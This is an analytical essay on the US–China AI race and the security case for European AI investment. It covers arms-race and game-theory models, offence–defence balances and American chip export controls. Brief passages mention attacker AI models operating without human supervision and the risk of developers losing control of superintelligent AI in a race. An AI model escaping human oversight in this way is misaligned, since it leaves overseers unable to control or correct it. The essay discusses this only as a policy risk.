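# The US–China AI Race and the Security Case for European AI Investment

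## The argument for European AI investment on security grounds

A common argument in European politics and industry holds that Europe must invest heavily in artificial intelligence because the United States and China are doing so, and because only AI can fend off cyberattacks made with AI. Patrice Caine, chief executive of the French company Thales, Europe's largest defence technology firm, gave a typical version on 1 October 2026. In a speech to customers, reported by CNA, he called for greater investment in AI-powered defences against a "frightening" increase in attacks. AI lets attackers work faster and makes sophisticated attacks easier, he said, and some models are beginning to operate without human supervision. States now attack private companies as well as government bodies, especially companies that run critical services. But defenders can use the same technology at the same scale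 and speed.

Thales sells such defences, and Caine was speaking at an event to promote them. He may still be right, and Thales sees many attacks in its work protecting networks, but evidence from people with nothing to sell would help. Caine also said only that defenders can use AI, while the full argument requires that nothing else will work. One of the new offerings was a partnership with Google Cloud to help companies work safely with AI, so a European champion was itself relying on an American supplier.

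### The four claims

The full argument contains four claims:

1. The United States and China drive each other's AI investment.
2. This forces others to invest.
3. Only AI can counter AI-enabled attacks.
4. So Europe needs AI that it controls itself.

These claims are less closely linked than speakers tend to suggest when they present each as leading to the next. If claim 1 were false and American companies built data centres purely for profit, with no thought of China, Europe would still face the same gap, so the pressure in claim 2 could remain. The remedy would differ, however, because rivals who arm out of mutual fear might agree to stop, while companies seeking revenue would not have that reason to.

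Claim 3 does not depend on the US–China rivalry. European governments worry about Russian sabotage and cyberattacks (Moscow denies responsibility), and criminals would use AI against European hospitals even if the United States and China were on good terms. The pressure to keep up and the need for AI in defence can each support Claim 4, the conclusion, but neither is enough to establish it.

### Rivalry, and the pressure to join in

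An arms race is a build-up in which each rival adds to its capability because the other does. The British and German navies before 1914 are the usual example. Two countries can also spend heavily on the same thing for unrelated reasons, so Claim 1 fails if American and Chinese spending would be about as high without the rival. The commercial motive is certainly strong. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today* calculates that a megawatt-hour of electricity, which cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025, would bring in around $8,540 if it ran the newest AI chips and the owner rented them out at Amazon's list prices. The chips are a large additional cost, but revenue on this scale would attract investors even without a foreign rival.

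Two states can also end up racing when neither wants to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces this to the lack of any authority above states to protect them. Each state looks after itself, but much of what it does for its own safety makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. This is the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else, but a state often has no such option. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also cut off German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw a weapon aimed at them. Jervis calls the British view half correct, because the German navy was an anti-British instrument but the British often overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed to Germany.

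Jervis's work also bears on claim 2, because he argues that the security dilemma is stronger when a state stands to lose more by holding back while others build. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until a threat on the Continent was clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and had to react early, because it would have been in grave danger by the time a threat was clear. Claim 2 holds that Europe's position in AI is like Austria's. The claim fails if Europe could let others lead, buy their products a year later and lose little by the delay. Whether a year matters depends largely on what an attacker with this year's model can do to a defender with last year's, which makes claim 3 relevant.

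### Whether only AI can counter AI

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, an exploit is a working way to abuse the flaw, and a patch is a change that removes it. If a web server hands over any file a visitor names, for example, the missing permission check is the vulnerability, a request for the password file is an exploit, and an update that adds the check is the patch. Once the owner installs the patch, that exploit stops working, whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

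Taken literally, the "only" in claim 3 is too strong, because installing updates promptly and separating networks well stop some AI-enabled attacks without any AI. A better version of the claim is about speed. If attackers can turn a flaw into an exploit in hours, and an organisation needs weeks to find and patch the same flaw, careful people with ordinary tools will keep losing. These times can be measured, so tests and real attacks can provide evidence for or against the claim.

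One of those quantities is the offence–defence balance, or how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Jervis asks whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset each dollar of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one side adds €100 of capability. If the other side can restore its safety with €50, and the first then responds with €25, the additions shrink and the build-up levels off. If restoring safety takes €200, each round is larger than the one before. Claim 3 concerns which tools work, but the balance determines whether buying them ever brings the spending to an end.

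Jervis adds a second condition, whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This is hard with AI, because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker, and a rival who watches the model improve can't tell which use its owner intends. Software patches are much more clearly defensive. When a company fixes a widely used program, its users in every country become safer, and only the people who planned to exploit the flaw lose. A European programme to repair software could therefore affect everyone else quite differently from one with the same budget that builds hacking tools.

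### From needing AI to controlling it

If claim 3 holds in full, Europe needs AI for its defence. It doesn't follow that the AI must be European, since Europe can also buy, borrow or download AI made elsewhere.

A buyer would usually want a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model at its release in August 2025. When the French company Mistral released a model of similar capability, Large 4, in October 2026, it was roughly a year behind its American competitors, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race*. Developers commonly keep such a model on their own computers and sell access through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends requests. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute HAI, found that 45 of 95 notable models from 2025 were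 available this way, more than in any other. This gives the customer excellent AI, but the seller or its government can cut off access.

Borrowing a model creates a similar dependence. A developer may withhold a model from sale but let a few chosen partners use it, and those partners are, if anything, more dependent on the developer's goodwill than buyers are.

Nobody can switch off a model that has already been downloaded to a European server. This option exists for open-weight models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that fix how a model behaves, so that anyone with enough computers can run it. The drawbacks are that the strongest models may not be available to download, the developer may never release the next version, and the user has to supply the compute, the computing capacity for training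 and running AI models. At the frontier, this means enormous machines. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading one in March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips and hardware worth $7 billion, and needed as much power as 250,000 households.

Claim 4 thus needs the further premise that AI from elsewhere is too unreliable, or too weak, to protect Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, supplied it at a press conference in Brussels on 30 November 2026. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, she warned that if Europe relies on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others". The American order that cut off foreign users in June 2026 gives some support to this worry.

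Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, accepts the premise but draws a narrower conclusion. Feng (2026), in *不足5%！* (“Less than 5%!”), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarises a September essay in which Draghi imagines a future American government making access to frontier models conditional on changes to Europe's digital rules or taxes. Draghi would let American operators supply most of the computing power from sites in Europe and insist on European control only for the most sensitive uses. This seems the most defensible form of claim 4, and it would cost far less than building a European replacement for everything.

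There is also a gap after claim 4, because investment may not give Europe control over the AI it uses. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, so a new European data centre replaces a dependence on foreign models with a dependence on foreign chips. That is probably an improvement, since a supplier can refuse future deliveries but can't easily take back chips it has already delivered. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future by a group of AI policy thinkers, argues instead that compute would give Europe leverage, because foreign governments and companies would hesitate to restrict a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's supply. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, leaves open whether a cheaper strategy of open-source and specialised AI could give Europe technological sovereignty,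 the ability to use critical technology without another state's consent, or would only reduce its dependence. Reduced dependence might be enough for defending a hospital network.

### Where the three start

Europe starts far behind on compute and models. The American and Chinese compute figures below come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. They cover chips since 2022 and are based on customs records and domestic production data. The investment shares are calculated from Stanford HAI's totals of $285.9 billion for the United States, $12.4 billion for China, $20.9 billion for Europe and $344.7 billion worldwide.

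| | United States | China | Europe | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | 72% | about 10% | about 5% | Epoch AI, October 2026; for Europe, Europe 2031, 2026 |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| Share of private AI investment in 2025 | 83% | 4% | 6% | Stanford HAI, 2026 |

Nobody disputes the order of magnitude for Europe. Bruegel puts the US share at around 78% for 2026, while the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026) gives 75%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, which cover only the machines in its dataset.

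China's AI computing capacity is especially hard to measure. Europe 2031 puts China's share at around 11% in gigawatts of power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed), because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese users access remotely in other countries, but the estimate is reliable only to within a factor of ten.

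The 5% figure may overstate Europe's position, because it includes all data centres in Europe, whoever uses them. Draghi points out that most of those under construction there serve large American technology companies.

The model counts also need care. Epoch AI's staff choose "notable" models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or citations, and they keep adding to the list. This may be why Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, used higher figures in November 2026. He cited 59 American models, 35 Chinese and again two European, according to the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg. One of the two European models is British, so the EU has only one. The counts also don't measure quality. Stanford HAI found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% in March 2026, even though the US led by 50 notable models to 30.

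The investment row shows that Europe attracted more private money than China, yet it produced a fifteenth as many notable models. Part of the explanation is that the investment figures leave out state money. Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The figures also leave out what big companies spend from their own earnings, because they cover only funding rounds such as venture capital. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are together forecast to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, while the EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion over several years. Anyone who reads claim 2 as a call to match American spending has to account for this difference.

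### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

Besides von der Leyen, the Commission's defence planners make the argument, and security agencies make parts of it. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a "global AI arms race" and cites a March 2025 Commission white paper that calls for Europe to keep up with strategic rivals and avoid technological dependence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025) starts from American and Chinese dominance and concludes that all of Europe must mobilise. The Europe 2031 group warns that Europe will be powerless as AI comes to dominate defence and cybersecurity, according to Semafor. A coalition that includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030 (Stanciuc,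 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year…*). Sellers are also prominent. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, told a Berlin audience in October 2026 that Europe's AI industry should get going, and promoted a modular system for building data centres quickly.

Most critics dispute the proposed remedy rather than the threat. Soumaya Keynes, in The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), compares trying to catch up by spending roughly €800 billion on a European frontier model to a weekend jogger's dream of sprinting at the Olympics. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks Europe can't match American spending on data centres and should build a market for compute instead. Another think tank, interface, doubts that Europe has enough frontier AI companies to fill the very large computing centres the EU is planning. A few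 critics object to the race itself. Clapp cites experts who warn that an AI arms race can have no winners and who want the United States and China to cooperate.

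## Mathematical models of an arms race

According to claim 2, American and Chinese investment forces others to invest. Mathematical models help to show when "forces" would be accurate. In some models, a country builds more because its rival does. In others, it would build just as much if its rival stopped. In still others, it would do best to stop if its rival did.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, began to write the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model has one equation for each of two rivals:

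dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, or their yearly spending on them, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky represents the first country's reaction to its rival. The more the rival has, the faster the first country builds, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term ax represents what Richardson called fatigue, which slows the buildup because arms are expensive and a heavily armed country tires of paying for them. The constant g, which he called grievance, represents what the first country would build even if its rival had nothing. For AI, g could also include commercial profit. The constants l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g.

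The build-up levels off if ab is greater than kl. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) describes this as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. For example, suppose two countries would each spend €10 billion a year for their own reasons, and a and b are both 1. In yearly steps, each country then spends €10 billion plus k times what its rival spent the year before.

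| Spending by each country, € billion | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious pair (k = l = 0.5) | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| Fearful pair (k = l = 1.2) | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 99.3 |

For the cautious pair, kl is 0.25, below 1, and each side's spending settles at €20 billion. Half of that is a reaction to the rival, and each side would spend the other half anyway. For the fearful pair, kl is 1.44 and spending grows without limit.

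The condition depends on the product of the two reactions, so a strong reaction from one country isn't enough to cause a runaway. If one country adds €2 for every €1 its rival spends, but the rival adds only 30 cents, kl is 0.6 and spending settles at €75 billion for the first country and €32.5 billion for the rival. So if American companies mostly chase revenue and barely react to China, China could react very strongly without setting off a spiral. Claim 1, that the two drive each other, requires both to react.

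Slow reactions can destabilise even the cautious pair. Faria and Martynyuk let each country respond to its own and its rival's past levels, and calculate the longest lag at which the balance stays stable. For the cautious pair, this is about 1.05 years. They correct an earlier analysis that had allowed a lag three times as long. With a lag above the limit, the countries overshoot, and any gap between them swings back and forth by growing amounts. The lag represents the time that intelligence work, parliamentary debates and factory construction take. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national AI power, also includes delays between spotting a gap and adding capacity, which differ for chips, electricity and skilled staff.

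The evidence for the model is weak. Richardson tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as in the runaway case. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that exponential growth can just as easily come from pressures inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third. Most surveys of later work find only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have ended around the time both became nuclear powers. A joint rise in American and Chinese AI spending is therefore poor evidence for claim 1.

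Richardson's model also fits AI less well than it fits battleships. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI has uses throughout the economy, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. In Richardson's terms, the civilian uses make g large, which raises spending even if neither country fears the other.

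### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory models players who think before they choose. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back or build, and each scores the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The American score comes first in each cell.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China builds |
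|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Stag hunt**

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States scores one point more by building than by holding back, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both build and score 2, although each would score 3 if neither built. Neither side has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because the other would gain by breaking it.

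The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but who will fail if one of them runs off after a rabbit. Only the top two scores in the table have changed places, so building while the other side holds back is now worse than restraint on both sides. Restraint can last if each side expects the other to hold back, because neither then has a reason to cheat, but if each expects the other to build, both build.

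How much trust this takes depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If we treat the scores as amounts, a country in the stag hunt should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being caught unarmed scores −5 instead of 1, that threshold rises to about 88%. Jervis used Austria to make this point, and also cites the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme to develop it argued that the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead meant almost certain catastrophe.

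Restraint can also survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose that one act of cheating means both build in every later round. Cheating then yields 4 once and 2 in each later round, while restraint yields 3 every round, so neither side gains by cheating if the chance of another round is at least 50%. This works only if each side can notice cheating and no single victory ends the game. People who expect the first very powerful AI to settle the contest therefore have reason to be more pessimistic than those who expect a long rivalry.

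Analysts disagree about which table fits AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the view that if our side doesn't build it, the other side will, and that would be worse. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that takes resources away from managing risks. In the model, exactly one country gets artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Both countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks look larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial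 General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) place AI closer to the stag hunt. They start from the assumptions usually used to justify a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people): that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race would also be extremely dangerous because it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. A state that wants to survive should then prefer mutual restraint to a race it might win.

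Both tables assume that each country would rather see both hold back than both build. Without that preference there is no dilemma. The preference is plausible for superintelligence but much less so for ordinary data centres, which earn money.

Analysts can also easily leave out restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo argued that if both Britain and Russia built one, Britain would have wasted its money but would be no worse off, while if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. European speeches that go straight from American and Chinese spending to the amount Europe must spend make a similar omission.

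### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race is about safety rather than spending. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

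A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is small, a team can easily take the lead by skimping on safety.

In a case worked out from the model's formulas, two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, with µ = 1, and each knows only its own capability. Each does best by setting safety at half its capability, so they choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.3 and score 0.4 and 0.3. The stronger team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. Had both taken full precautions, they would have scored −0.2 and −0.4, and the same team would have won with no risk of disaster.

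If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome is worse. The leader knows that its lead is only 0.2 and that the other team could score 0.6 by abandoning safety entirely. To be sure of matching that score, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

These results are for one pair of teams. The next table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, again with µ = 1.

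| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. More teams usually raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell when cutting corners on safety would change who wins.

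I would not build policy on the result about information, because it comes from a model of a one-time choice and later work points the other way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Governments also need information to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

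Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition itself erodes safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Playing an experimental game is very different from making government decisions, but people building an AI industry from behind might feel the same temptation.

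The model gives little direct support to claim 2, because teams in it can't buy capability. Capability is assigned by chance, and each team chooses only how much safety to give up. If anything, the model counts against Europe joining the race, because at enmity 1 a third equal team would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But this result assumes that Europe would be as likely to win as the other teams, which it currently isn't.

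### When self-interest leads to a pause

Armstrong and colleagues leave out the possibility that a disaster is worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and find conditions in which a purely selfish state would stop developing superintelligence. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence in October 2025, and this is a reason to examine how they reach the result.

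In one model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. Pausing is completely safe, but if a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. If there is no catastrophe, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. The more capable state is more likely to win, but a parameter, σ, adds uncertainty. When σ is small, a slight lead in capability almost guarantees victory.

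For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| | A state pauses if its rival does | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

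In the first row, if the states think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt and need to trust each other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. So in this model, which payoff table fits AI depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be. A smaller prize makes racing less attractive. So does uncertainty, because it makes extra speed less likely to decide who wins.

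Inequality between the states creates another problem. When one state leads by 0.3 and σ is 0.1, the weaker state has about a 5% chance of winning if both pause and an 18% chance if it races while the leader pauses. The leader is willing to pause, but the weaker state will race unless it puts C above 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

The researchers argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. I find this part weaker than the mathematics, because a government can be concerned and still race. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that acts once and, as the researchers acknowledge, it stops as soon as one state succeeds, though the loser might carry on. It covers only superintelligence, so a stable ban would not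 affect the AI that criminals already use against companies and hospitals.

### A rivalry coefficient

A much shorter model goes straight to the idea that states care about their relative position. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, define a state's security as

U = m − ψM

where m is its own AI capability, M is its rival's, and ψ (the Greek letter psi) is the rivalry coefficient. If ψ is 0, the rival's progress doesn't matter. If it is 1, only the gap between the two counts. They assume that making AI safer slows the growth of its capability, and conclude that each state will cut safety to the lowest workable level, below what would be best for both. They offer this as a sketch, with a full treatment to follow.

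An arms race can be a prisoner's dilemma, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose ψ is 0.8, so a state loses 0.8 units of security for each unit of capability its rival adds. Either state can add 5 units of capability by giving up other things worth 2.5 units of security. A state that builds alone gains 2.5, while its rival loses 4. If both build, each gains 5, loses 4 to the other's progress and gives up 2.5, which leaves it 1.5 worse off than if neither had built.

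In this formula, however, an extra unit of a state's own capability is worth exactly 1, whether the rival has 10 units or 1,000. The rival's build-up makes the state less secure but gives it no additional reason to build, and if the rival stopped, the state would want just as much capability as before. The formula explains why neither side will pause first, but it doesn't include the reaction to a rival's build-up that claim 2 needs. For that, each further step behind would have to reduce security by more than the last, so that a bigger gap makes the next unit of capability more valuable. This may well be true of a country whose defences are about to fail, but it is an extra assumption, which people leave out when they infer "we must match them" from rivalry alone.

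### A third player far behind

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by arguing that superintelligence would require concentrated computing power and talent. Europe is better described as a third player well behind the other two. The following comparison is original, unpublished reasoning with invented numbers. It takes only its formula for winning from Roussel and colleagues and extends it to three players.

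Suppose three competitors race for a single prize worth €1,000 billion. The leaders have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, the late entrant has 0.3, and σ is 0.1. The entrant's chance of winning is about 0.07%. Doubling its capability to 0.6 raises that chance to 1.3%, an improvement worth about €12 billion. Reaching 0.9 would raise it to 21%, worth over €200 billion. Nearly all the benefit comes from the increase between 0.6 and 0.9, so an attempt to catch up that stops halfway gains little.

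The result depends on how predictable the race is. With σ at 0.5, the same doubling raises the entrant's chance from 12% to 20%, an increase worth about €79 billion. The case for entering is stronger if the next breakthrough could come from almost anywhere than if the biggest computers will win. What the losers get also matters. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the country that comes second still benefits from adopting the winner's AI, and a bystander might too, if the winner allows it.

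The single-prize race therefore supports a demanding version of claim 2, in which a latecomer should invest if it can get close to the front or if the race is wide open. Otherwise, it does better to spend its money elsewhere.

Defence is different because its value doesn't depend on coming first. Suppose AI-enabled attacks cost the same latecomer €40 billion a year, and defences at a level of 0.5 would stop three quarters of the damage. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 would then save €30 billion a year, even though both leaders remain far ahead. Going on to 0.9 would add little. A hospital can keep its records safe with defences good enough for the attackers it faces, even if they aren't the best in the world.

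But if attackers get better models and the sufficient level rises to 0.7, defences at 0.6 are no longer enough, and the latecomer has to spend again. Foreign progress forces investment here only once it reaches someone who attacks Europe, whether through theft, open-weight releases, ordinary sales or a hostile government's own programme.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies Richardson-type equations to attack and defence with AI. In this model, whether harm is contained or runs away depends on how fast defenders can prevent it compared with how fast growing capability creates new ways to cause it, rather than on a balance of armaments. To illustrate, if AI exposes 100 serious flaws a month and defenders can fix 120, the backlog shrinks. If they can fix only 80, it grows by 20 a month, even if their budget is much larger than the attackers'.

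*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) expresses the offence–defence balance for AI as a ratio, with values below 1 favouring defence. In this model, the defender's own AI also makes the attacker's investment more effective, so the ratio rises as defences grow, and the defender can gradually lose an early advantage. Buying more of the same defensive AI may then add less and less safety.

Defence thus supports a more modest version of claim 2, that Europe has to keep investing enough to stay above a moving threshold. I think this version is much easier to justify than the call to match the leaders.

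Smith notes that adding a third country can make an arms race unstable even when each pair of countries would be stable. In the earlier example of Richardson's yearly steps, two countries that each add 60 cents for every €1 the other spends settle at €25 billion each. With three countries, each responds to two rivals, adding €1.20 for every €1 that each rival spends, so spending grows without limit. This happens only if the two leaders respond to the newcomer. Washington and Beijing might well respond to a European programme for the most powerful models or for hacking tools, but they would be unlikely to respond to one that repaired software.

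## American chip controls and China's response

If the United States and China drive each other's AI investment, as claim 1 holds, each would have acted differently without the other. American controls on chip sales to China are a good test of this because officials have to publish the rules and usually explain them. An export control requires government permission before a technology goes to foreign countries or users. It takes capability away from a rival without adding any at home, so it isn't itself a step in an arms race, but it could start one if the rival responds by building the technology itself.

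### Why Washington chose chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and very few companies can make the fastest chips for it. Nvidia and a few other American firms design most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and a small group of American, Dutch and Japanese companies supplies most of the machines TSMC needs. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data as fast as they can process it. This hardware has to be physically shipped across borders, whereas a trained model can be sent as a file. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*.

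Washington can apply its export controls to the Taiwanese factories through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire, a former American official, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking tools are among the strongest instruments the United States has in its technological competition with China.

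### Four years of controls and reversals

The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) up to September 2025, and official rules and press reports after that.

| Date | American decision | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools going to China | Nvidia loses the Chinese market for its A100 and H100 |
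| October 2023 | Wider performance limits; licences also for Chinese companies' operations abroad | The weaker A800 and H800 need licences too |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools; 140 additions to a trade blacklist | China finds it harder to make its own AI chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | None: the Trump administration drops it in May |
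| Spring 2025 | Licence for Nvidia's H20 | Nvidia needs permission for its main Chinese product |
| August 2025 | Reversal: approval of the H20 for 15% of the proceeds | Legal sales can resume |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Reversal: case-by-case approval of the stronger H200 | China can apply for much better chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Chinese companies may lose access to chips abroad |

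The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, explained the first rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Officials wrote that China wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030 and was using supercomputers to watch its citizens and modernise its army. One of the rules barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

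Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800 for China. It reduced the speed at which the chips exchange data to 400 gigabytes per second, which put them below the limits. In October 2023 the bureau began to judge chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of calculations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia then offered the H20, which calculates more slowly but has fast memory and runs trained models well. The bureau later restricted the H20 too.

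The Diffusion Rule exempted 18 partner countries from licensing, so at least nine of the EU's 27 members would have needed licences for advanced American chips. Industry and allied governments protested (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The H200 decision was the largest reversal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP, including the H200, which has about 16,000. A seller must show that its exports won't delay American customers' orders, and it can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers.

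Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved 879,000 H200 chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100, so delivering all of them would have added almost a third to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. Few arrived at first. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of this generation of chips in the quarter to late October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. It then stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the main advocate of sales to China, had left the company the week before in a scandal that also drew attention to smuggling.

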